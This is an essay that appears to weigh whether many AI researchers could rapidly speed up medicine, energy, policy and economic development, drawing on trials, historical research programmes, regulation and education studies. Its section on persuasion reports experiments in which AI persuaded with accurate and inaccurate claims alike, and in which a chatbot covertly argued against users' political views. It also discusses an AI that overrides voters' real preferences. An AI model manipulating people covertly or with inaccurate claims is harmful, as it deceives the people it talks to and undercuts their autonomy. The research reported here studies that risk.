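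Imatinib, a drug for chronic myeloid leukaemia, shows how fast a trial can go when a drug works extremely well. In its first trial, blood counts returned to normal in 53 of the 54 patients who received an adequate dose. American regulators approved it in 2001, less than three years after the first patient took it. The earlier research was much slower. Imatinib blocks the product of a faulty gene, which is created by an abnormal chromosome that researchers noticed in 1960. They needed about 30 years to show that this gene could cause leukaemia.

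Amodei expects the delay for a good drug to fall to about one year from start to finish, and thinks "a few tries" at each problem would be enough. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Teslo calls a similar prediction by Amodei flawed and argues that the biggest barriers to progress are rarely a lack of intelligence. The disagreement matters because tries happen one after another, so a decade has room for one at the usual pace, three at imatinib's pace and ten at Amodei's. His forecast for medicine could still hold if trials took three years, but not if they took ten. Whether three years could become normal depends on rules and funding as well as on better drugs.

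### Fusion power

Talented researchers have worked on fusion, the process that powers the Sun, since the 1950s, but it still supplies no electricity to any grid. They understood the physics of the reaction well from the start. It is hard to keep a gas at more than 100 million degrees stable for long enough, and researchers could not reliably predict how the gas would behave in a larger machine without building one.

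Each machine is therefore one round of the experiment, and a round can take decades. JET, a European machine, began operating in 1983 and in 1997 produced fusion power equal to about two thirds of the power used to heat its fuel. Its much larger successor, ITER, grew out of talks between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1985. In 2006 the partners signed the agreement to build ITER, which they expected to start in about 2016. In 2024 its managers proposed to start research in 2034 and full operation with fusion fuel in 2039.

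Fusion has never had a crash programme, so it can't fairly be counted as a failed one. In 1976 American planners estimated that a demonstration fusion plant could run by about 1990 if the government spent as much as researchers could usefully absorb, but might never run on a flat budget. The budget later fell. The planners may have been far too optimistic, but nobody tested their faster schedule. Some companies now use stronger magnets to build smaller machines, which should at least shorten each round of building and testing.

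American energy research as a whole had more money than fusion but less focus. The Congressional Research Service puts its cost from 1974 to 2008 at $118 billion in 2008 dollars, compared with $22 billion for the Manhattan Project and $98 billion for Apollo. But at its peak it took only 0.1% of national output in a year, against 0.4% for each of those two projects. It also had several goals that sometimes conflicted, and its inventions had to compete in a market. When oil prices fell in the 1980s, a programme to make synthetic fuels lost much of its purpose and closed.

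### What large programmes left behind

A crash programme that pulls researchers away from other work could speed up progress while it lasts but slow it afterwards. The most systematic evidence suggests that no such slowdown followed in the fields that American wartime research supported. Gross and Sampat collected all 2,254 contracts of the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which Bush ran. The Office spent more than $9 billion in 2022 dollars. At the height of the war, the government was funding the research behind nearly one in eight American patents.

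"America, Jump-Started" compares clusters, each one area of technology in one US county, by the share of their 1940s patents that the wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development had funded. Before 1940, patenting in these clusters had grown at similar rates. By 1970, those with the largest wartime share were producing 40 to 50% more patents a year than those with none. Neither later government funding nor the wartime contractors' own patents explain the gap. New firms and inventors had gathered around the wartime work.

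Some of that gain may have come from inventors moving from other places, so Gross and Sampat also compared countries. In the most heavily funded technologies, American patenting grew over 50% more after the war than British and French patenting, relative to technologies without such funding. The programme therefore probably did more than move inventors around the United States, although it may have drawn some away from other technologies.

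The medical part of the US research programme in World War II cost about as much as four hours of the war. Gross and Sampat (2025), in *The Therapeutic Consequences of the War*, describe its wartime results as mixed but its later influence as large. NBER's *Long-Term Effects of the US Medical Research Effort During World War II* reports that, decades later, the programme was still associated with about 60% more research in subjects that had been new at the time and almost 20% more in established ones. The kinds of drug it had worked on also yielded more new medicines in the 1950s and 1960s. Huetsch, Krueger and Ludwig (2026), in *The Medical Expansion, Life Expectancy, and Endogenous Directed Technical Change*, also conclude that wartime spending was important in launching modern medicine, though their result comes from an economic model.

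The space race had much smaller lasting effects. NASA and its contractors employed more than 400,000 people in 1965, and the first astronauts landed on the Moon eight years after President Kennedy set the goal. NASA tended to hire firms that were already doing well, and Kantor and Whalley (2025), in *Moonshot*, had to account for this when measuring the economic effects. They used declassified CIA reports on Soviet spacecraft to define space technology, then searched older American patents to find which industries in which counties had specialised in it before 1958. They followed those industries until 1992.

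Kantor and Whalley told the American Economic Association in *Technological spillovers* (2025) that the industries grew by 35 to 50% more than others but did not become much more productive, and that neither their neighbours nor other local industries benefited. Each dollar of spending raised local output by about 30 cents. Ordinary government spending raises it by 60 to 80 cents, according to Florida State University (2026). An earlier draft by Kantor and Whalley estimated $1.60 rather than 30 cents, so the exact number is uncertain, but neither version found any sign that useful technology spread locally. According to the draft, the data covered only manufacturing and left out universities and NASA's own laboratories, where some of the benefits may have appeared.

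The two sets of results are compatible because one mostly counts patents and the other measures output and productivity. Kantor's explanation is that Apollo combined existing ideas and sped up their development without adding much new knowledge. That is evidence against expecting such programmes to produce general economic growth, but it supports the narrower claim that a large group can reach a technical goal sooner.

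### Were the successful goals simply ready?

Governments may launch crash programmes when a goal is already within reach, so that the extra people get credit for progress that was about to happen. Gross and Sampat reply that the wartime office chose projects for their military urgency, not their commercial promise. It took on problems on which progress had stalled, such as microwave radar, and some that nobody had attempted, such as a controlled nuclear reaction. But it also considered feasibility, and all four programmes they describe in detail in the earlier study started from existing basic science.

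The office's work on penicillin shows that its experts could not simply pick the goals that were ready. The office pursued two routes to the drug, growing the mould and chemical synthesis. Its medical leaders expected synthesis to be cheaper and more practical, and some scientists promised results within months. The chemists failed, and nobody found a practical way to make penicillin entirely from simple chemicals until 1957. Growing the mould worked. In 1942 firms made enough each month to treat about 40 patients, and by June 1945 they made enough for about 650,000. The office succeeded because it had funded both routes, although the prospect of synthetic penicillin also made some firms hesitate to build plants for the natural version.

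The malaria programme had a similar result. It tested more than 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people, and found chloroquine, which became a major drug after the war. But during the war soldiers relied mainly on atabrine, a pre-war drug, once researchers had worked out that it was safe and how to use it.

The objection is therefore right about the basic science but not about the rest of the work. The successful programmes began when researchers could already name a few plausible routes to the goal, even if they didn't know which would work. They had enough money to try several routes at once and to start building before they had the results. They could also tell fairly quickly whether something had worked, and a buyer or user was waiting for the product. Cancer research in 1971 had money but no such list of routes, and its tests took years. Fusion researchers had several routes, but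 each test required a new machine and the money was never certain.

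## Laws, institutions and habits as limits on progress

A new drug helps nobody until a regulator permits it, somebody pays for it and doctors prescribe it. The third premise is that social factors like these leave room for faster progress, or that skilled people can ease them. The best-known doubters expect these factors, rather than weak AI, to limit progress. In *Why I think AI take off is relatively slow*, Tyler Cowen doubts that people and institutions will keep up with AI models, and he writes that none of his views rest on pessimism about what the models will be able to do.

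### Slow sectors and weak links

Cowen's first argument is about *cost disease*, which the economists William Baumol and William Bowen described in the 1960s. Playing a string quartet takes as many musicians and minutes as it did in Beethoven's time. But the players now earn far more, because other industries have become more productive and would otherwise hire them away. Services that do not improve therefore get relatively expensive and take up a growing share of the economy.

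Suppose that 50 workers make goods, 50 care for people, and everyone wants goods and care in a fixed proportion. If AI makes the goods workers ten times as productive, only about 9 of them are still needed and the other 41 can move into care. Output of both rises by about 80%, but care now employs 91 of the 100 workers, so a second tenfold improvement in goods adds only about 9%. *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient, gives a similar example in which people write 100 times faster and the economy only doubles.

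Cowen told Patel that government, health care, education and non-profits make up about half of the American economy. He expects them to use AI badly and thinks better alternatives would take something like 30 years to replace them. Patel objected that cost disease depends on a shortage of workers, whereas AI could give every barbershop a thousand times as many. Cowen replied that other inputs would still be scarce.

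The answer depends on why a sector is slow. A string quartet is slow because the audience wants to hear four people play. A university is slow for social reasons if it could use AI tutors but its committees spend years planning for them, and Cowen has to show that such reasons will last. Cost disease also limits the size of the whole economy, and research is only a few per cent of that economy, so laboratories could make discoveries ten times as fast for years before national growth rose much.

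His second argument uses the *O-ring model*, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In some kinds of work, the weakest contributor determines how good the result is. Cowen thinks humans will soon be the weakest contributors, so much of an AI's extra ability will be wasted whenever it has to work with them.

The model allows for large gains before that happens. In the economist Michael Kremer's version, the qualities of all the steps multiply. If a project has ten steps and people get each one right 90% of the time, the project succeeds about 35% of the time. If AI does nine of the steps perfectly and a person still does the tenth, it succeeds 90% of the time. After that, a more capable AI can raise the success rate only by taking over the last step or helping the person do it better.

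Cowen's argument requires the value of extra intelligence to fall quickly, but it doesn't require demand for intelligence to be fixed. Some critics still accuse him of a "lump of intelligence" fallacy, after the mistaken belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work to share out. They expect people to find new uses for cheap intelligence, as happened with cheap labour and computing. Cowen's main evidence is that IQ has only a modest effect on wages. That is weak evidence about research, because most of the benefit of a discovery goes to people other than the discoverer, and because the mathematics contestants' later careers suggest that ability matters a great deal in research.

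Cowen's argument from the history of technology is stronger. Electricity arguably took up to forty years to spread through the economy. He expects AI to spread faster than electricity did, but more slowly than most people who build it think.

### Four large industries

The economist Eli Dourado made the case sector by sector in *Heretical thoughts on AI* (2023). He asked what had held back productivity in four large American industries, which together make up more than a third of the economy, and whether better software would remove those obstacles.

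- *Housing.* Land-use rules are the main reason that homes in big cities are so expensive. Dourado had also expected the internet to undercut estate agents, but they still took nearly 6% of the price of most homes.
- *Energy.* Anyone who wants to build a wind farm, a transmission line or a nuclear plant faces years of permits, public opposition and lawsuits.
- *Transport.* Supersonic flight over land had been illegal for 50 years, and the government was resisting smaller crews on cargo trains.
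- *Health.* The cost of a clinical trial had risen from about $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, mostly, in Dourado's view, because the industry is dysfunctional.

He expected AI to transform the media, where few rules would limit it, but they make up only about 2% of the world economy. Computers and smartphones had already improved the design of turbines and aircraft without affecting the obstacles on his list, and he saw no reason why AI would be different.

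AI might even strengthen some of these obstacles. The Gradient quotes the journalist Callum Williams, who points out that someone who opposes a new building can now use AI to write a polished 1,000-page objection in five minutes, which somebody then has to answer.

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, in *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, considers an engineer's suggestion that AI could soon bring clean drinking water to struggling cities in poor countries. Engineers already know what a good water system looks like, but residents do not want to pay higher bills, and unionised workers fear automation will take their jobs. Business owners object to months of torn-up streets, and the finance minister has other priorities. In some cities, armed gangs buy water where it is cheap and resell it at extortionate prices. Fukuyama concludes that a superintelligent machine might understand these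 obstacles but would have no way to overcome them.

The example shows that knowing the right policy is not enough. Skilled people may still be able to carry it out, since many cities that once faced similar opposition have reliable water today. Somebody had to compensate the workers, phase in the bills and overcome resistance from the people who profited from scarcity. Amodei's claim is about people who can act, so it depends on how often that kind of work succeeds and how much of it AI could do.

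Most of these examples also concern the use of technology rather than its discovery. They are much stronger evidence against rapid progress on social problems than against rapid progress in biology or mathematics.

### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is the usual example of a working technology that society has held back. France brought more than 50 reactors into service in about 15 years and has since got roughly 70% of its electricity from them. For each unit of electricity, nuclear power has killed far fewer people than coal, even counting the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima. Yet nuclear power's share of the world's energy has not grown since the 1990s.

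The physicist Bernard Cohen blamed regulators for most of the rise in the cost of American nuclear plants. Large plants finished in the early 1970s typically cost about $170 million, while similar ones finished in 1983 cost about $1.7 billion, more than four times as much after adjusting for inflation. Cohen argued that regulators kept adding requirements, often to half-built plants, so crews had to tear out and redo finished work while interest on the loans mounted.

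In a later analysis, published in 2020, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues examined the costs of American nuclear plants item by item and attributed less of the increase to rules. They found that "soft" costs, such as engineering and supervision, made up more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that. In recent plants, labour productivity was up to 13 times lower than the industry had expected. But nobody can neatly separate the costs of rules from other costs, because a rule that demands more paperwork also requires more engineers and leaves builders waiting.

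Two of the newest American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, ran into trouble even after the regulator licensed them in 2012. They opened in 2023 and 2024, seven years late, and cost about $35 billion instead of the expected $14 billion. Work had started before the detailed design was complete, suppliers delivered faulty parts, and the main contractor went bankrupt. Partly because of the earlier rules, the industry had built very little for three decades and had lost its experienced crews.

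Demand mattered too. American electricity use grew by about 7% a year until 1973 and much more slowly afterwards, and utilities were already cancelling reactors before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. South Korea, which repeatedly built a few standard designs, reported falling costs.

So rules probably account for much, but not all, of the rise in American reactor costs. Extra reactor physicists would have done little to limit that rise. Good engineers and managers could have reduced the part caused by poor planning, as long as utilities kept ordering enough reactors for them to learn from each one.

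### Cheap improvements that nobody opposed

Two sets of experiments looked at improvements that, unlike nuclear plants, cost almost nothing and had hardly any opponents. This makes it easier to see whether governments use good evidence when they have it.

Results from Brazil are more encouraging. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) first tested whether officials want research. They gave 764 officials, mostly mayors, tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States, and let them trade some tickets for the results of a study on early childhood programmes. On average, the officials gave up tickets worth about $36. They also revised their own estimates towards the study's findings, and did so more when the study was large, though about a quarter did not change their estimates.

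The second experiment measured what mayors did. Hjort and colleagues randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors due to attend a convention and invited them to a 45-minute session. A presenter explained that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes and described the trials that had shown this. Of the invited mayors, 38% came. About 15 to 24 months later, attending had raised the chance that a municipality was sending such letters by 10 percentage points, from a base of about a third. Because most of the invited mayors did not attend, the average increase across everyone invited was only about 4 points.

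So for some of these mayors, the obstacle was a lack of knowledge. But reminder letters are cheap and bring in money, so the policy was easy to adopt. The session may also have worked partly by drawing attention to tax collection rather than through the evidence itself.

American cities had even better conditions for adopting evidence, but they did worse. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 cities had run with a team of behavioural scientists between 2015 and 2019. Each trial tested a letter or email meant to get people to do something, such as pay a fine on time. City staff had helped design the messages, and the cities had cleared any legal or political obstacles beforehand. On average, the messages raised the share of people who responded from about 15% to 17%.

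The cities went on to use only 27% of the messages, and the evidence made little difference to which ones they kept. They kept 30% of the messages that had clearly worked and 25% of those that had not. Cities were much more likely to keep a message if they had already been sending something similar. They kept the new version in 14 of 21 such cases, compared with 6 of the 52 cases where the trial had introduced a new letter.

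DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this to inertia. A department that already sends a letter only has to change the wording. A new letter has to become part of somebody's job, and after most trials of new letters the city sent nothing. The same gap appeared between trials within a single city, which is evidence against the explanation that better-run departments were the ones already sending letters. Researchers and behavioural scientists who forecast the results expected a gap of 11 percentage points, but it was 55. In the Brazilian data, too, the research session apparently had more effect where the municipality was already sending some kind of letter.

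The cities improved outcomes by an average of 0.9 percentage points, but would have improved them by 2.7 if they had adopted every message that worked. City employees said that priority from their leaders would help most, ahead of money, staff and training, and ranked stronger evidence near the bottom. More researchers producing better trials would therefore have changed little. More capable administrators might have changed a good deal, since continuing to send a letter takes little work, but someone in charge would have had to ask them to do it.

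### Rules that have changed

Drug regulation shows that formal rules can change quite fast when a treatment works very well and organised people demand it. In October 1988 more than a thousand AIDS activists protested at the headquarters of the US drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Some had taught themselves immunology and trial design, and they later won seats on research committees. In 1992 the FDA formally allowed *accelerated approval*, which lets a drug for a serious disease be sold because it improves a biological marker, before anyone has shown that patients live longer. That year Congress also passed a law that made companies pay for more reviewers, and typical review times roughly halved over the following decade. In 1996 the FDA approved indinavir, one of the drugs that turned HIV into a manageable disease, in 42 days.

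A cure for a common disease would create a similar lobby. That is the best reason to think the approval bottleneck Cowen describes would loosen if AI produced much better drugs rather than just more of them.

Regulators have changed several rules on trials recently, without a crisis to force them:

- In April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to replace many of the animal tests it requires for antibody drugs. In June it created vouchers that promise selected companies a final review in one or two months instead of about a year.
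- In November 2025 its leaders described a new route for treatments made for a single patient's mutation, which nobody could test in an ordinary trial. In early 2026 they said that one large trial with supporting evidence, instead of two, would normally be enough for approval.
- Britain passed new trial regulations in April 2025, and they took effect in April 2026. One application now covers both the regulator's and the ethics committee's review, and lower-risk trials need little more than a notification. The government also set a target of cutting the time to set up a trial from about 250 days to 150.

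These changes are useful but small compared with a tenfold speed-up, because they shorten the waits before and after trials much more than the trials themselves. For a drug that spends ten years in trials and review, cutting the review from a year to two months saves ten months, and setting up each of three trials 100 days faster saves about ten more. With both changes, the drug would take a little over eight years. Dropping the second large trial mostly saves money, since companies often run the two large trials at the same time.

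Looser rules can also go wrong. In 2021 the FDA gave accelerated approval to aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, because it removed amyloid from the brain. The agency's outside advisers had found no convincing evidence that it helped patients. Few doctors prescribed it, and its maker abandoned it in 2024.

### Winning people over

The AIDS activists succeeded partly by persuading officials, and AI is already more persuasive than expert humans in typed conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with nearly 19,000 such conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved people's views on British policies by about 8 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved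 them by nearly 5 points more. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and AI raised it by 21 pence.

AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from how much it can say. When Hackenburg and colleagues made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it was no more persuasive than they were. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation under these limits, compared with about 37 without them. Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones.

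Five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again.

People had also been paid to have these conversations, which lasted about 14 minutes. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion during ordinary chatbot use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it for everyday tasks. For some, it covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, support had moved by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, although a finer scale showed a small effect. A single open argument about the policy moved other participants by 21 points.

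Four in ten people in the covert group never encountered the argument, even after Velez and colleagues added prompts to encourage talk about economics. When it did come up, it was usually mentioned only in passing. People whose habits gave the chatbot more than twice as many opportunities to make the argument were no more persuaded than the rest. Participants also found the chatbot slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. A company could make its chatbot argue more forcefully, but users would be more likely to notice and leave.

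Even a large and lasting change of opinion would leave many of these obstacles in place. For years, polls have found that more than 80% of Americans want background checks on everyone who buys a gun, but Congress has still not required them. In the city trials, everyone whose approval mattered had already agreed to the letters. Fukuyama's water sellers know where their income comes from, so no argument will make them welcome a public pipe, though money or a police force might. Both supporters and opponents of a change can use persuasive AI.

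The Brazilian experiment suggests that informing the few people with the power to act is more promising. AI could also do some of the dull work that follows a decision, such as drafting the rules, designing compensation for those who lose out and making sure the letters go out each month. The persuasion experiments provide little evidence of how well it would do that work.

### Limits that people want

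Better research affects rules that rest on a mistake differently from rules that express what people want. The American ban on supersonic flight was partly each. In 1964 the government flew jets over Oklahoma City to produce about eight sonic booms a day for six months. Afterwards, roughly a quarter of residents said they could not learn to live with the noise. They were stating a preference, and better engineers would have had no right to tell them they were wrong. The mistake was that the 1973 rule banned speed rather than noise, so it would have stopped a quiet supersonic aircraft too. In June 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to repeal it and set a noise standard instead. Research can help here by making supersonic aircraft quiet enough for people to accept.

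A reasonable test is whether a rule's supporters would still want it if they knew the relevant facts. Someone who opposes a reactor because they believe nuclear power kills more people than coal might change their mind on learning that it kills fewer. Someone who knows the figures but still does not want to leave radioactive waste to later generations has a preference that more data will not correct. Both kinds of voter probably supported Germany's decision to close its reactors, the last of which shut down in 2023. An AI that persuaded all of them with a large number of claims, accurate or not, would override the second group as well as the first.

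Some limits exist to protect people from researchers. Doctors could test drugs faster if they did not have to ask patients for consent. The United States requires consent partly because government doctors spent 40 years watching hundreds of Black men in Alabama go untreated for syphilis. The requirement would be just as justified if the researchers were far more intelligent.

Often, though, people want different things. Homeowners who block new flats may understand the effects and still prefer their street as it is, while the people who would have lived in the flats usually have no vote there. Experts can estimate how much rents would fall and suggest ways to share the gains. But whose wishes should count is a political question, and better analysis may not settle it any faster.

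## Social problems that have yielded to expertise and those that have not

Some social problems persist even though almost everyone wants them solved. Parents, teachers and politicians all want children to learn to read, and hardly anyone gains when they don't. The economist Richard Nelson spent more than thirty years asking why skilled people solve some social problems and make no progress on others. In *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977), he asked why a country that could land astronauts on the Moon could not fix its poorest neighbourhoods. He thought politics was part of the reason, but also that in many cases nobody knew how to solve the problem. In his essay *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How* (2003), he asked why medicine and computing had advanced so much further than education.

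### Why medicine improved faster than teaching

Money explains some of the difference. Drug companies have neglected tropical diseases because most of the patients are poor. But Nelson noted that many needs remain unmet even though a much better way to meet them would be very profitable. Progress also varies widely within medicine. When he wrote, doctors could cure most cases of Hodgkin's lymphoma and testicular cancer, but breast cancer still killed many people despite far more research.

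His own explanation has four steps:

1. *Practice improves fastest where strong science supports it.* An aircraft engineer can reject most bad wing designs by calculation, but nobody has a theory that can do the same for lesson plans.
2. *The science is strong because researchers can experiment on the practice.* Nelson thinks this is the deeper cause. Each version of a wing gives engineers something to measure, and the measurements improve the theory.
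3. *Results carry over from the laboratory to ordinary use.* A wing behaves in the air much as it did in the wind tunnel. A teaching method that works in a university's model school may fail in the school down the road.
4. *People can tell whether a change is an improvement.* Nelson's slides, *The Uneven Evolution of Human Know-how*, ask for standards of performance that are clear, stable and fairly easy to apply. A new way of teaching may take years to show its lasting effects, and people disagree about which effects matter.

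Teaching does badly on all four. Much of it is *tacit*, meaning that skilled teachers can't fully put what they do into words, and the results of teaching depend on how a particular group of children behave together.

Nelson likes to contrast education with scurvy. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind gave sick sailors different remedies and found that citrus fruit worked. Nobody knew why, but any sailor could follow the instruction to drink the juice. Education researchers have found that pupils come to class with their own ideas of how the world works, and may return to them after the exam unless the teacher engages with those ideas. This is useful to know, but a teacher still has to work out what to do.

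Without a theory of why a remedy works, people can easily spoil it. The British navy had been preventing scurvy with lemons, but in the 1860s it switched to West Indian limes, which contain much less vitamin C, and scurvy returned on a later Arctic expedition.

Nelson's *How Medical Know-how Progresses* (2007) argues that scientific knowledge and medical practice do not always advance together. Cataract surgery improved enormously because of plastic lenses and better tools, with hardly any new knowledge of the eye. Scientists had found the genetic cause of cystic fibrosis but still had no cure when the paper was published. In 2019, however, thirty years after the gene was discovered, American regulators approved a drug combination that helps the faulty protein work in about nine out of ten patients. The American death rate from breast cancer has also fallen by more than 40% since 1989. So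 a field that seems stuck may still be making slow progress, and a list of hard problems can go out of date within twenty years.

### Three rules for a technical fix

In 2008 Nelson and Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, proposed three rules for judging when research is likely to solve a social problem. Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* summarises them:

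- The technology must contain most of the cause and effect that connects the problem to its solution.
- People must be able to judge its effects by fairly clear and uncontroversial standards.
- Research is most likely to be decisive when it improves a standardised technical core that already exists.

Vaccination meets all three conditions. The vaccine itself produces nearly all the benefit, so an overworked nurse in a badly run clinic gets much the same result as an excellent nurse. Some people have always opposed vaccines, but it is hard to dispute that a vaccine works when the disease disappears, and improvements to vaccines have resolved many of the objections. No method of teaching reading has gained similarly lasting or widespread acceptance. Sarewitz and Nelson saw no compelling evidence that reading instruction had become more effective over a century.

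They would still fund research on problems that fail the rules, but would expect any success to take a long time and the risk of failure to be significant. The third rule is also of limited use for predicting what a very large group of researchers could do. It explains why vaccines kept improving, but not how anyone got the first one, which Edward Jenner developed in 1796 from a folk belief that people who had caught cowpox did not get smallpox. A country of geniuses might contribute most by finding new technical cores, but the rules can't predict how often it would succeed.

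### Smallpox

In 1967, when the World Health Organization (WHO) began its final campaign against smallpox, the disease was killing about two million people a year. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. The campaign cost roughly $300 million, and the WHO seldom had more than about 150 international staff working on it at once.

By 1967 the smallpox vaccine had existed for 170 years without ending the disease. Freeze-drying now allowed it to survive tropical heat, and a new two-pronged needle needed only a quarter as much vaccine and took minutes to learn to use. The strategy also changed. The WHO had planned to vaccinate at least 80% of the population in affected countries. But in late 1966 the American doctor William Foege faced an outbreak in Nigeria with too little vaccine for everyone. His team searched for cases and vaccinated the people around them, and the outbreak stopped.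 Other countries adopted the method, and in India more than 100,000 workers searched house to house for cases. Towards the end of the campaign, some teams in South Asia vaccinated people by force.

Smallpox was an unusually good target for eradication. It infected only humans, produced a rash that anyone could recognise, and left survivors immune. One vaccination protected people for years and left a scar that showed who had received it. In 1955 the WHO began a campaign to eradicate malaria. It freed many countries of the disease, but mosquitoes became resistant to the insecticide, and the WHO gave up on worldwide eradication in 1969. The polio campaign began in 1988 and aimed to finish by 2000, but the virus is still circulating. Only about one polio infection in 200 causes paralysis, so health workers can't find most of the people who are spreading it.

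Guinea worm, a parasite that people catch from drinking water, fits the three rules less well. No vaccine or drug works against it. Health workers gave villagers cloth filters, treated ponds and persuaded people with emerging worms to stay out of the water. Annual cases fell from about 3.5 million in 1986 to around 15 in recent years. Persuasion can therefore work on a very large scale, at least when the instruction is simple and everyone can see whether it has worked.

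Amodei expects AI to improve the modelling and logistics of such campaigns, and guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. He also expects new technology to make the campaigns easier. For example, a one-time malaria vaccine would be much simpler to distribute than a treatment people need each time they catch the disease.

### How much credit East Asia's planners deserve

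Amodei's main economic example is East Asia, where several economies grew by about 10% a year for long periods in the late twentieth century. He credits planners who focused on a few important policies, such as promoting exports, without trying to control the whole economy. South Korea's income per person rose about tenfold between 1960 and 1995.

Economists disagree about how much planners contributed to economic growth in South Korea and Taiwan. Alice Amsden and Robert Wade gave them a great deal of credit. Governments steered cheap loans to chosen firms and could withdraw support if the firms failed to export. Nathan Lane's *Manufacturing Revolutions* (2025) found that the industries South Korea targeted between 1973 and 1979 grew faster than others and kept their advantage after the policy ended.

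Hong Kong, however, grew at a similar rate with very little planning. Alwyn Young calculated in 1995 that most of the region's growth came from more people working, more schooling and more investment. He estimated that productivity in manufacturing and services rose by less than 2% a year in South Korea and hardly at all in Singapore. In *The East Asian Miracle* (1993), the World Bank attributed most of the growth to basics such as low inflation, good primary schools and high savings, and doubted that promoting particular industries had helped much.

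Young's figures don't make the planners irrelevant, because somebody had to keep inflation low and build the schools. But able officials in India and much of Latin America also chose industries to protect, with much worse results, so judging planners by East Asia alone is another case of survivorship bias. Good decisions probably mattered a lot, but economists still can't say with much confidence which ones. Exports gave South Korea something like Nelson's clear measure of success, since foreign customers had no reason to buy bad products to please the Korean government. But there was no standard set of policies that other countries could copy and expect to work.

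China relied more openly on trial and error. In the late 1970s some villages began letting families farm their own plots and keep what they grew beyond a quota. Leaders who saw the results allowed the practice to spread, and the national grain harvest rose by about a third in six years. Better analysis might have led them to this policy sooner, but they also had to be willing to let villages try something that contradicted official doctrine.

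Amodei is less confident about economic growth because economies face many human constraints and are intrinsically complex. He doubts that AI could solve the "socialist calculation problem", the question of how a central planner could replace the information that people reveal through market prices. He also mentions corruption, which causes poverty and is made worse by it.

His hopeful scenario, which he calls a dream rather than a forecast, is that developing countries' economies grow 20% a year. He writes that this would raise sub-Saharan Africa's GDP per person from about $2,000 to China's present level in five to ten years. Even ten years is slightly optimistic, because at that rate reaching China's $13,000 would take just over ten years with a constant population, and about twelve if the population keeps growing at roughly 2.5% a year.

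### Schools

American schools spend more than twice as much per pupil, after inflation, as they did in the early 1970s. Between 1971 and 2012, nine-year-olds made solid gains on national tests, but the average reading score of 17-year-olds rose only from 285 to 287 on a 500-point scale. The older students' scores somewhat understate the schools' progress, because more disadvantaged children stayed in school. Still, forty years of extra money and research produced much less progress in education than in medicine.

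Experiments in schools have produced good results. In the late 1980s, Tennessee randomly assigned more than 11,000 pupils to small or ordinary classes, and those in small classes did better by about 0.2 standard deviations. California reduced class sizes statewide in 1996. It suddenly had to hire many thousands of extra teachers, a lot of them inexperienced, and the benefits were smaller and harder to detect. The Tennessee experiment had measured the effect of smaller classes when the supply of good teachers was almost unchanged.

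An experiment in Kenya directly tested whether a successful programme could be copied. Tessa Bold and colleagues reported in 2018 that extra teachers on short contracts raised test scores by nearly 0.2 standard deviations when a charity ran the programme. In schools randomly assigned to a government version with the same contracts, scores did not improve. The government could easily copy the contract, but it could not easily reproduce the supervision, prompt payment and freedom from union opposition that made it work.

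Sarewitz and Nelson may have been too pessimistic about reading, though. Trials generally favour systematic phonics, which teaches children the links between letters and sounds. In 2013 Mississippi began training teachers in such methods, sending coaches to weak schools and holding back eight- and nine-year-olds who could not read well enough. That year its fourth-graders scored 12 points below the national average, but by 2024 they were 5 points above it. Part of the gain probably comes from holding children back, since weak readers are then a year older when they take the test. The state's eighth-graders also still score below average. But the improvement is large for such a poor state, and it came from applying existing research thoroughly.

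### Rossi's iron law

In 1987 the sociologist Peter Rossi proposed an "iron law" of evaluation, that the expected effect of any large social programme is zero. He added a "stainless steel law", that the better designed an evaluation is, the more likely it is to find no effect.

Rossi had seen this in his own work. In an early 1970s experiment in Baltimore, small weekly payments to released prisoners appeared to reduce arrests for theft. He then helped evaluate larger versions that Texas and Georgia ran through their ordinary state agencies. In those, people who received payments were arrested about as often as people who did not. One reason may be that recipients lost the money if they found a job, so fewer of them worked.

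Later evidence often supports him. The Coalition for Evidence-Based Policy counted 90 educational programmes and methods that the US Department of Education's research institute had tested in randomised trials since 2002. Only 11 had clearly positive effects. In 2019, Hugues Lortie-Forgues and Matthew Inglis examined 141 large trials in Britain and the United States and found an average gain of 0.06 standard deviations, which is small but not zero.

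Some programmes have had large effects that early evaluations missed. Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that began in 1994, offered poor families vouchers to move to better neighbourhoods. For years, researchers found almost no effect on earnings or test scores. In 2016 Raj Chetty, Nathaniel Hendren and Lawrence Katz looked again at children who had moved before they were 13. By their mid-twenties they were earning about 31% more than similar children whose families had not received vouchers. Older children had gained nothing, so the effect had not shown up in the average for all children. The earlier evaluators were competent, but they could not have measured this effect until the younger children had grown up.

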